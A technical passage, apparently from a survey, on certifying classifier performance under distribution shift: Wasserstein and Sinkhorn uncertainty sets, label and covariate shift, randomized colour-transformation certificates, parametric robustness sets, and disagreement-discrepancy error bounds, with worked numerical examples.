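Labels are harder to check in representation space. If Cert-DG moves the features of a dog towards those of a horse, nobody can tell from the new features alone which animal they represent. Someone would first have to find an image that produces them.

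### The case that worst cases are unrealistic

Real data often come from a continuous distribution, but the Wasserstein worst case around a sample is discrete. In *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) therefore question whether robust training guards against the right family of distributions, and whether it makes models too conservative.

They replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds a charge for precision. Besides the cost of moving the data, an adversary pays $\varepsilon$ times the relative entropy of the transport plan. This quantity is large when the plan sends each example to an exact spot, and small when it scatters examples according to a chosen reference distribution $\nu$. At price $\gamma$, the worst case spreads an example $z_0$ over the input space with a density, relative to $\nu$, proportional to

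$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)}{\gamma\varepsilon}\Big).$$

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the density concentrates at the point where the Wasserstein adversary would put the example. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) compares the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn worst-case distributions for a quadratic loss. The Wasserstein one has only two points, while the Sinkhorn one is continuous and shifts towards $\nu$ as $\varepsilon$ grows.

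For example, suppose a one-dimensional input lies at distance 1 from the boundary, the loss is zero-one, $\gamma=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\nu$ is uniform along the line. The Wasserstein adversary moves the whole example to the boundary, so the error is 100%. The Sinkhorn adversary starts from a normal distribution centred on the example, with standard deviation 0.5, and multiplies the density beyond the boundary by $e^4\approx55$. After normalisation, about 56% of the example's mass lies beyond the boundary.

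Requiring the worst-case distribution to be continuous, instead of a set of separate points, would not by itself lower the Wasserstein worst-case loss. We can take a worst-case distribution from a slightly smaller ball and add a little random noise to every point. The result is continuous and still inside the original ball, and its average loss is almost the same if the loss is continuous and doesn't grow too quickly. The same construction works for the zero-one loss if we first push the moved points just past the boundary. Sinkhorn's method is less pessimistic because it forces the data to spread out substantially.

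The direction of the worst-case change is a stronger reason to doubt that it occurs naturally. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, a random change to the input typically shifts the score by about $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the most damaging change of the same length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random change would have to be about 55 times as long as the worst one to have the same effect. Natural changes aren't random noise, but there is no particular reason to expect them to follow the direction in which one network is weakest.

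Researchers disagree about how realistic the distributions in a Wasserstein ball are. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) argues that turning the Wasserstein problem into an adversarial search can be too conservative. Instead, it builds the uncertainty set from diffusion models, which learn to generate data that resemble their training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) also uses generative models to look for realistic worst cases. But *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) lists capturing realistic perturbations as an advantage of Wasserstein sets.

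Part of the disagreement may come from comparing the Wasserstein ball with different sets. The ball is more realistic than a set that can only reweight existing examples, because cameras and customers do produce inputs that were not in the training data. But it also includes a lot of noise that would never appear in a real photograph, so it looks less realistic when compared with the set of photographs a camera could take.

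Another, more basic reply to the charge of pessimism is that even a very unlikely worst case can belong in the uncertainty set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes such a set as the distributions consistent with the available information. On this reading, a ball contains every distribution its user hasn't ruled out and assigns them no probabilities. But the likelihood of the worst case matters when someone has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection against it.

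Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proposes algorithms that produce the worst-case distribution together with the robust model, and suggests using the distribution to generate stress-test scenarios. Someone who knows the application can then examine the scenarios and reject the impossible ones.

### What an attacker can do

An attacker can search for the damaging direction, so the argument that it rarely arises by chance does not apply. The attacks in the previous section found it, even on networks designed to resist them.

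However, an attacker may face different limits from those the ball imposes. A spammer can rewrite only his own messages, so if he sends 1% of all messages, he can add at most 1 percentage point to the error rate, however much he changes them. In the logistic example, he could produce the distribution with 1% errors and a cross-entropy of 0.90, but not the one with 10% errors. A filter that rejects inputs unlike any in the training data could also block the inputs he had moved a distance of 10.

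A limit on the average distance fits an attacker who uses up resources with each unit of change, or who must keep the average change across all traffic small to avoid detection. A pointwise limit better describes an attacker who can alter every input slightly but none of them by much.

Attackers can also choose inputs instead of altering them. Hendrycks and colleagues built the test set ImageNet-A by downloading labelled photographs and keeping only those that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. The photographs are real, and people have checked their labels.

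In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested other networks on ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A distribution selected to defeat one model can therefore be much less damaging to a slightly more accurate one.

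### Shifts that nobody chose

Robust training can help even when no attacker is present. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced for up to 400 steps per episode. During robust training, they shifted each new state towards one that was worse for the agent. They then tested the robust agent and an ordinary one under changes to the physics that neither had encountered in training.

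| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 steps | 334.0 steps |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 steps | 400.0 steps |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 steps | 398.5 steps |

A heavier pole or stronger gravity makes the system less stable, which resembles what the adversary did during training. Protection against artificial worst cases can therefore carry over to an ordinary change that affects the system in a similar way, though this result comes from a small simulated task with only a few variables.

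Results for image classifiers in 2020 were much less encouraging. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so they tried to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They used models with standard training to estimate the expected accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the original set. A model's effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds that estimate.

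One of the shifted test sets was ImageNetV2, which consists of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to PGD attacks, the correlation was $-0.05$, so it was almost no help in predicting how well a model would cope with this natural shift.

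Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and some models trained on far more data showed no gain.

Adversarial training did help in one kind of natural test. Taori and colleagues took short sequences of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on the frame where it did worst. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such dataset and 4.9 on the other. This test resembles a worst-case search over small moves, except that every candidate is a real image. But comparable models without adversarial training had higher accuracy on the worst frames, because their ordinary accuracy was higher to begin with.

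These correlations describe image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, and may not hold for newer models trained on much larger datasets. They also concern accuracy under attacks, and a model's certified loss could predict natural accuracy better or worse than accuracy under attacks does. Mehra and colleagues provide some evidence on certified loss. After DR-DG training lowered it, a model's loss varied less across unseen distributions, but accuracy fell on most held-out domains.

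In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) write that modern language models are also brittle on data that differ from their training data. They divide a shift into a part that researchers can observe and a part that they can't, and argue that established remedies deal only with the observable part. For example, someone could correct for a change in the topics of customer complaints, but not for a change in the writers' circumstances if the text doesn't mention them. Such unobserved variables can distort both a model's training and the estimate of its performance on the target distribution.

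### When the same input gets a different label

A photograph of a dog shows a dog no matter where it was taken. But in census data, two people with the same recorded age, education and occupation may have very different incomes because of a factor the data leave out. If that factor differs between two places, the relation between input and label differs too.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied such changes in five datasets about people and traffic. They looked at 169 pairs of source and target, mostly different places, for which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a change in the label relation accounted for over half of the drop. (Their introduction gives a figure of 80% for pairs in which this was the main cause.)

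They divided up the drop in performance using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The method compares source and target on the same mix of inputs, drawn from the kinds that occur in both.

1. Keep the source's label relation, and change its mix of inputs to the shared mix.
2. Keep the shared mix, and change the label relation to the target's.
3. Keep the target's label relation, and change the shared mix to the target's own mix.

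The drop in accuracy at step 2 is the part due to the label relation. The rest comes from changes in the inputs.

One of the models predicted from Californian data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and 89% of this drop came from a change in how the label relates to the features. The largest differences were among college-educated people in business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language played a part, so they added each person's English proficiency to the data. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference in South Dakota.

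*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*, a later study by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, analysed 7,650 source-target pairs from three tabular datasets. Like the earlier work, it found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels are more prevalent in tabular data, while changes in the inputs are more dominant in image data.

A ball that puts an infinite distance between different labels handles these shifts badly. In the earlier example with points at $+1$ and $-1$, suppose 10% of the labels flip at each point. The model's error rises from 0% to 10%. The classes are still equally common, so an adversary could produce the same distribution by moving 10% of the data a distance of 2 without changing their labels. The average distance moved across all the data is 0.2, so a large enough ball contains this shift.

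If 10% of the $+1$ labels flip and none of the $-1$ labels do, the overall error is only 5%. But the class frequencies change, so no ball of this kind contains the resulting distribution. The same is true of the shift from California to Puerto Rico if a smaller share of people earn over $50,000 in Puerto Rico. A model with a low certified loss could still do badly there.

The example also limits the earlier objection about wrong labels. An image labelled $+1$ in the middle of the other class is probably mislabelled, but in a table with missing variables, such a point may be a real person whose circumstances weren't recorded. A worst-case distribution can therefore be possible for census data even if it would be absurd for photographs.

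Some of the loss after such a change is unavoidable. When 10% of the labels flip at both points, no model that sees only $x$ can have an error below 10%. Retraining on the same inputs would not remove this error, so in that case a high loss on the target is a reason to collect another variable, as Liu and colleagues did.

Liu and colleagues also tried several distributionally robust training methods on seven of their shifts. These methods did well on three shifts and worse than other methods on the other four, and their results depended heavily on the settings. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the uncertainty sets contained no information about the target. Performance improved markedly when they used target data to choose the settings. The methods mainly reweight training examples or groups, so the results don't show how training over a Wasserstein ball would have performed.

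### Three uses of a certificate

Someone who expects an attacker should take a high certified error at a small radius seriously. An attack can confirm that a distribution with high error exists within that radius, and people can check whether they would still give the altered inputs their old labels. Even at tiny radii, ordinary image networks usually misclassify altered images that people would label as before. The remaining questions are whether an attacker can make such changes to real inputs, how many inputs they could change, and how much harm the resulting mistakes would do. The answers also determine whether the certificate should use a pointwise or an average limit on the changes.

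For natural drift, a small labelled sample from the target is usually more informative than a certified loss. In the Californian example, Liu and colleagues added 250 target examples to the training data. Accuracy improved more when they took these from the group whose relation between inputs and labels had changed most than when they chose them at random. Without target data, one can still test the model on past shifts and ask which missing variables might change. A high certified loss is weak evidence that the model will fail under drift, and a low one gives no guarantee if the relation between inputs and labels changes.

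Comparing models by their certified cross-entropy can favour less confident models. In the average-distance ball, reducing the logistic model's weight from 10 to 2 lowers its worst-case cross-entropy without changing any of its decisions. If the goal is accurate decisions, comparing certified error rates is fairer, with the same distance and radius for every model and a radius small enough that the labels stay correct. The comparison should also include accuracy on several natural shifts, adjusted for ordinary accuracy as Taori and colleagues do. If one model has the lower certified error and the other does better on natural shifts, the choice depends on whether the user expects attackers or ordinary change.

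## Which assumptions about the target tighten a certificate, and what do they give up?

A Wasserstein ball contains many distributions that will probably never occur, and an assumption about the target removes some of them. The worst-case loss is a supremum over the distributions that remain, so an assumption can lower it but can't raise it. But the guarantee then covers only targets that satisfy the assumption.

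Assuming that every input shifts by the same vector tightens the certificate, but the certificate then doesn't cover shifts that affect only some inputs. Suppose the four points with margins 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a new camera shifts them all by the same vector. The Wasserstein distance is then the length of that vector, so within the ball of radius 0.5 no point can move more than 0.5. Only the nearest point can reach the boundary, and the worst-case error falls from 43.75% to 25%. But a camera that affects only the two nearest points could bring all of the first point's mass and three quarters of the second's to the boundary. That target is also at distance 0.5, and its error is 43.75%.

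An assumption about the target lowers the certified loss only if the calculation uses it. The duality formula lets every example move separately, so it gives 43.75% here even when the user is sure that all inputs will shift together. Features that no input produces present the same difficulty, because the formulas for a linear last layer have no simple way to exclude them.

### Mixtures of known domains

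Mehra and colleagues note that some work on domain generalisation assumes the target is a mixture of the source domains. If domain $i$ has loss $L_i$ and makes up a share $\lambda_i$ of the target, then

$$\text{target loss}=\sum_i\lambda_iL_i\;\le\;\max_iL_i.$$

The certificate is the largest loss on any one domain, and it is tight because the target could consist entirely of that domain. Computing it requires only labelled examples from each domain, not a distance, a search or access to the network.

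For example, Liu and colleagues' income model had an error of 18.3% in California and 28.6% in Puerto Rico. Apart from sampling error, its error on any mixture of those two populations is at most 28.6%. If people in Puerto Rico make up no more than 30% of the target, the limit falls to 21.4%. Both limits hold even though income relates differently to the recorded variables in the two places, a change that a Wasserstein ball handles badly.

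ERM can still leave this certificate high, because a small domain contributes little to the average loss. If a model has 2% error on a domain with 95% of the data and 40% error on the other domain, its average error is 3.9%, but its certified error over mixtures of the two is 40%.

Assuming that the target is a mixture of the training domains excludes every new domain, including some that seem to lie between the old ones. In a mixture of digits rotated by 0° and 15°, every digit has one of those two angles, so the assumption excludes a set of digits rotated by 7.5° as well as a set rotated by 45°.

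Other papers that Mehra and colleagues cite assume instead that the source and target domains are all random draws from one larger population of domains. This assumption allows new domains but gives a weaker guarantee. If researchers test a model on $n$ domains held out from training, the chance that the next domain produces a higher loss than all of them is at most $1/(n+1)$. With two held-out domains, as in many benchmarks, that chance can be as high as one in three.

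### Limits on how much more common an example can become

Suppose no kind of example can be more than $k$ times as frequent in the target as in the source. The most damaging target then gives $k$ times the weight to the $1/k$ of the data with the highest loss and drops the rest. The certificate is the average loss over that fraction. If the source error is $\varepsilon$, the certified error is $\min(k\varepsilon,\,1)$. For $k=2$, an error of 5% can rise to at most 10%.

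This limit greatly reduces the problem of high certified losses for ERM. For any non-negative loss, including cross-entropy, the certified loss is at most $k$ times the source loss, which ERM tries to minimise. For $k=2$, a source cross-entropy of 0.05 gives a certified loss of at most 0.10, provided that the 0.05 was measured on held-out data.

The Hellinger certificate described earlier covers the same targets if its radius is at least 0.54. At that radius, its bound for a model with 5% error is 72%. Most of the difference between the two bounds comes from targets that make the misclassified examples far more than twice as common.

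Like the reweighting balls described earlier, this set excludes new inputs, so a slight blur that changes every image can violate the assumption for every $k$.

Choosing $k$ may also be hard. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors order a laboratory test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, and a model learns to treat the order as a sign of disease. Suppose the target can keep any 20% of the healthy patients and any 20% of the sick ones, which corresponds to $k=5$ within each group. The worst target then contains only healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who didn't, since each of these makes up 27% of its group. No hospital would adopt such a testing policy. Even with $k=2$, an adversary could raise the testing rate of healthy patients to 54% and lower that of sick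 patients to 46%.

A more specific assumption is that only the shares of known groups can change. Suppose 90% of scans are healthy and 10% show a disease, and a model misclassifies 3% of the healthy scans and 23% of the diseased ones. Its overall error is 5%. If the share of diseased scans can at most double, the worst-case error is $0.8\times3\%+0.2\times23\%=7\%$. If an adversary could instead double the share of misclassified scans, it would be 10%.

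### Changes in the classes alone, or in the inputs alone

The groups in this example are the classes. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If $q(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$ in the target and $e_y$ is the model's error on that class, the target error is exactly $\sum_y q(y)e_y$. With labelled source data and a range for each class frequency, one can calculate the worst case directly.

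Weber and colleagues use the assumption differently. They show that under label shift the Hellinger distance depends only on the class frequencies $p(y)$ and $q(y)$:

$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\Big)^2}.$$

Raising the diseased share from 10% to 20% gives a distance of 0.10. At that radius, the paper's general bound is 12.9% for a model with 5% error. Label shift alone can raise the error to at most 7% within the same radius, so the remaining 5.9 points come from other kinds of shift in the ball.

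The general bound stays valid if the target contains a small share of a class absent from the source. The exact formula can't be used in that case because it has no value of $e_y$ for the new class.

Label shift, unlike the Wasserstein balls used so far, covers a clinic where a disease is twice as common as in the training data, if the scans in each class look like the training scans for that class. It does not cover a clinic with a different scanner, or one that sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

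Some measures of performance don't change under pure label shift, such as the AUC, which Weber and colleagues also certify. For two classes, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so it depends only on the distribution of inputs within each class.

Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that the distribution of inputs changes but each input's label probabilities stay the same. How much this tightens the certificate depends on why the model makes errors. If each input has a fixed correct label, an adversary can still make the misclassified inputs more common, and the worst-case error in the Hellinger ball of radius 0.10 remains 12.9%. If the errors are all due to unpredictable labels and the chance of error is 5% for every input, changing the distribution of inputs leaves the error at 5%.

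The covariate shift assumption would also correct the labels in a Wasserstein ball, since an image altered until it shows a different digit would take that digit's label. But calculating the worst-case loss would then require the correct label of every moved input.

This assumption excludes the change in how income relates to the recorded variables, which caused most of the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico.

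### Transformations with a known form

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the target differs from the source by a particular kind of transformation, such as a change of colour. Three numbers describe a colour change, one each for the red, green and blue channels. Adding 1 to a channel's number doubles that channel's intensity, and the whole image is then rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest colour change that turns one into the other, or infinite if no colour change does.

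Their method changes the model as well as the uncertainty set. Before classifying an image, the model applies a random colour change to it. Two images that differ by a small colour change then lead to nearly the same distribution of randomised images, so the model is right about equally often on both. More precisely, its chances of being right differ by at most the total variation between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Averaging over a transport plan gives

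$$\text{target accuracy}\;\ge\;\text{source accuracy}-\psi(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average distance moved and $\psi$ is a concave function that limits the total variation at each distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the three colour numbers, $\psi(\epsilon)=\mathrm{erf}\big(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error function. With $\sigma=10$, doubling the red intensity of every image lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

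For some transformations, the bound does not depend on distance. If the model rotates the hue of each image by a random angle around the whole colour circle, two images that differ only in hue produce the same distribution of randomised images, so $\psi$ is zero. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for hue shifts of any size. They also certified 87.1% accuracy for colour changes of any size, using a model that keeps one of the three channels at random and rescales it. A Wasserstein ball in pixel space that contained such large colour changes would also contain distributions on which the model fails completely.

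These guarantees apply to the randomised model, not to an ordinary ERM model. Kumar and colleagues trained their networks on randomly transformed images, and certified accuracy roughly increased with the amount of randomness in training. A model that ignores colour also loses information. That loss may do little harm when telling aeroplanes from frogs, but it would make the model a poor choice for judging whether tomatoes are ripe.

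The set of allowed targets is narrow. A new lamp that tints every photograph would be covered, but if the camera also adds a little noise, the target is at infinite distance. Kumar and colleagues say that fixed distances like theirs may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave weather, user preferences and facial expressions to future work.

### Changes to chosen mechanisms

Thams and colleagues let the user choose which parts of the data-generating process can change. In the laboratory example, the policy for ordering tests might change while the patients' ages and the accuracy of the tests stay the same. The vector $\delta$ contains the amounts that a change in policy adds to the log-odds of testing healthy and sick patients. The user limits the length of $\delta$ to some value $\lambda$ and looks for the worst $\delta$ within that limit.

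Finding the exact worst case is generally hard, so they approximate the loss near the source by

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top a+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top A\,\delta.$$

The vector $a$ shows how fast the loss changes as each mechanism begins to shift, and the matrix $A$ shows how those rates change. Both can be estimated from source data, and known algorithms quickly find the worst $\delta$ for this approximation.

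For the model with 5% error on scans, a rise in the diseased share from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to the log-odds of disease. The approximation estimates the model's error after this shift at 6.9%, while the exact figure is 7%. For a rise to 50%, it estimates 12.4% instead of 13%. Both estimates are too low, so the method does not supply a strict certificate. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on how far off the approximation can be, but the bound depends on how the loss behaves throughout the shift, not only on the source distribution.

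They tested the method on a network that classified the gender of computer-generated faces. Because the images were generated, they could produce each shifted dataset and measure the true accuracy. The shifts changed the frequencies of attributes such as baldness and lipstick, using 31 log-odds parameters and $\lambda=2$. Accuracy was 91.2% on the source and 87.4% on average under the worst shifts the method found. The predicted accuracy was 86.3%, which this time was slightly too low.

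A direct search that reweighted the source images did worse than the approximation. The shifts it found lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, not the estimated 82.1%. The estimate was too low because a few images received large weights. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of 100 simulations and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for the direct search.

The worst shift is easy to interpret, which is an advantage over a ball. In one typical case, baldness rose from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and fell from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men. Someone who knows the application can judge whether such changes are plausible and tighten the limits if they are not.

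The method does not cover changes in the images that leave the attributes the same, such as those caused by a new camera. It also requires the user to have recorded the relevant attributes. Thams and colleagues warn that a set of changes that omits important real ones can create false confidence.

### Certificates for text models

Some of these bounds need only a score for each output, so they also apply to language models. Weber and colleagues certified a BERT model on Yelp reviews and a DeBERTa model on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both models choose from a fixed list of labels.

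A model that writes free text can have a certificate of this kind if someone marks each answer as acceptable or not. If the model fails on 5% of a random sample of source prompts, and no kind of prompt is more than twice as common in the target, it will fail on at most about 10% of target prompts. The guarantee does not cover prompts unlike any in the source, such as those an attacker invents to make the model fail.

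### Bounds that use unlabelled target data

Someone who has unlabelled inputs from the target can avoid searching a whole set of distributions, because only the correct labels are unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the target error by searching over possible labels instead.

They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy $\Delta$ is the critic's rate of disagreement with the model on the target minus its rate on the source. If the critic's answers were the correct labels, $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in the model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels cause no larger rise than the critic does. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the target error is then at most

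$$\text{source error}+\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\alpha)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples. Suppose a model has 5% source error, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. The first two terms add up to 22%. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, the last term adds 3.4 points. With only 68 target examples, the size of some of their test sets, it would add almost 19.

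The case for the assumption is that nobody chooses the true labels to make the model fail. If the labels were as bad as possible, the model would get every target input wrong, which hardly ever happens. Rosenfeld and Garg also limit the critic to a linear function of the network's features or class scores, and cite evidence that such functions can label shifted data accurately. A true labelling rule would have to be unusually complicated to do more damage than every such critic.

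However, Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The theorem therefore turns a question about the model's error into one about critics, and the evidence for the answer is mostly experimental.

The bound was tested on 11 image datasets, with models trained by ERM and by methods that adapt to the target. The table gives results for the models whose training was not meant to make source and target features indistinguishable. The third and fourth rows show earlier methods, which estimate the error but are not designed to bound it.

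| Method | Average distance from true error | Share of cases in which true error was within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 25.6% |

Restricting the critic to class scores halves the average distance but makes the assumption riskier, because it leaves fewer labelling rules that could do as much damage as the true one.

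The bound failed more often for models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which penalise any difference between source and target features. With the critic on class scores, it held in only 75% of cases. A critic with a large discrepancy can be used to tell the two domains apart. If $\Delta=0.4$, checking whether the critic agrees with the model identifies the domain with 70% accuracy when both domains are equally common. Training that removes feature differences therefore makes every critic's discrepancy small, whatever the true error is.

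A change in the relation between inputs and labels can invalidate the bound. If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs but 10% of their labels are flipped, a model with no source error will have 10% target error. The bound stays at zero apart from the sampling term, because every critic has zero discrepancy when the input distributions match.

### A search that finds too little disagreement

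The bound also depends on finding a critic with a large enough discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can miss part of the discrepancy when there are more than two classes. If the search finds too little discrepancy, the bound looks tight but may be too low.

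An unrestricted critic maximises the discrepancy by disagreeing with the model on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, however, disagreeing lowers the critic's loss only on inputs that are more than 1.8 times as common. Suppose half of the source inputs become 1.5 times as common in the target and the other half become half as common. The best critic disagrees on the first half, which gives a discrepancy of $75\%-50\%=25$ points. A critic that minimises the loss agrees with the model everywhere, so its discrepancy is zero. For a model with 5% source error, the bound from this second critic would be 5% instead of 30%, before the sampling term.

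Marchant and colleagues propose a new loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. They present a proof that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, training with this loss finds the largest discrepancy. The result seems to need a further condition, because the loss doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes. For the inputs that become 1.5 times as common, the best value of $p$ is 40%. A critic that spreads the other 60% evenly over nine classes still gives the model's answer the highest probability.

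In practice, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. But when Marchant and colleagues set a low failure rate, the bounds failed more often than that with either loss. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but their check left out domain-adversarial models, which Marchant and colleagues included.

In another test, Marchant and colleagues altered up to half of the target inputs to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. They conclude from these experiments that the assumptions behind such bounds may not hold in practice. The argument that nobody chooses the labels to make the model fail offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the inputs.

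### What can be checked before deployment

Without data from the target, one can check an assumption only against past shifts and knowledge of how the data arise. If an assumption held on 30 independent past shifts, and the next shift is of the same sort, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 10% of such shifts. This is weak support for a system where a single failure would do serious harm.

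Unlabelled target inputs can refute several assumptions but can't prove them:

- In a mixture of source domains, every feature must have a frequency between its lowest and highest frequencies in those domains. If 15% of people in one source domain and 20% in the other are over 60, a target with 30% is not a mixture of the two.
- If night-time images grow from 5% to 15% of the data, then $k$ must be at least 3.
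- The model for scans flags 3% of healthy scans and 77% of diseased ones. Under label shift, the share it flags in the target must lie between those values. If it flags 85%, something else has changed.

A few inputs are enough to detect some shifts. Marchant and colleagues used a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, which trains a critic to disagree with the model on target inputs and reports a harmful shift if the critic disagrees much more than it would on source inputs. They applied the test to heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With the new loss, the test's AUC for telling shifted samples from unshifted ones was 0.908 with 10 records, 0.984 with 20 and 1.000 with 50. The test can't detect a shift that changes the labels but leaves the inputs the same.

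Rosenfeld and Garg found that they could partly check their assumption by looking at how quickly the critic trains. A critic with enough features learns to agree with the model on the source faster than one with too few. They turned this into a score that correlates roughly with the bound's tightness, but they describe it as imperfect.

Checking whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed requires labelled target examples. With enough of them, one can measure the model's error on that target directly, so a certificate is useful mainly for later shifts. For transformations, the best data are pairs of images of the same scene before and after the change, because they show whether anything besides colour changed.

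It also matters how much of the target breaks an assumption. Suppose the certified error is 10%, but 5% of the target consists of scans from an unfamiliar machine, which the assumption doesn't cover. Even if the model gets all of those wrong, its total error is at most $0.95\times10\%+5\%=14.5\%$. If every scan instead comes from that machine and is slightly altered by it, the whole target breaks the assumption and the same calculation gives a limit of 100%. Assumptions about mixtures, groups and classes can therefore tolerate a few strange examples, but none of them gives a useful guarantee when every example changes slightly.

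The table compares the assumptions. The gains come from different examples, so they don't rank the assumptions against each other.

| Assumption | Gain | Excluded shift | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs shift by the same vector | Worst-case error of the four points falls from 43.75% to 25% | Only inputs near the boundary move | Pairs of inputs from before and after the change |
| Target is a mixture of known domains | Error is at most the highest domain error, 28.6% in the census example | Any new domain | Unlabelled target inputs can refute it |
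| No example becomes more than $k$ times as common | 5% error rises to at most 10% for $k=2$ | New or altered inputs | Unlabelled target inputs can refute it |
| Only class frequencies change | Worst-case error falls from 12.9% to 7% in the scan example | New scanner, or earlier stage of disease | Labelled target examples; unlabelled ones can refute it |
| Only inputs change, not their relation to labels | From no gain to a fall from 12.9% to 5%, depending on the cause of errors | Same recorded inputs, different outcomes | Labelled target examples |
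| Only hue changes, with a randomised model | 87.9% certified accuracy for any hue shift | Noise, blur or any other change to the image | Pairs of images of the same scene |
| Only chosen mechanisms change, within limits | Estimated accuracy of 86.3% under the worst shift found, without a strict guarantee | New camera, or a change in an unrecorded attribute | Attribute frequencies in the target, and knowledge of the process |
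| True labels raise the error no more than the critic does | Bound about 15 points from the true error on average | Changed labels for the same inputs, or inputs chosen by an attacker | Labelled past shifts, and partly the critic's training |
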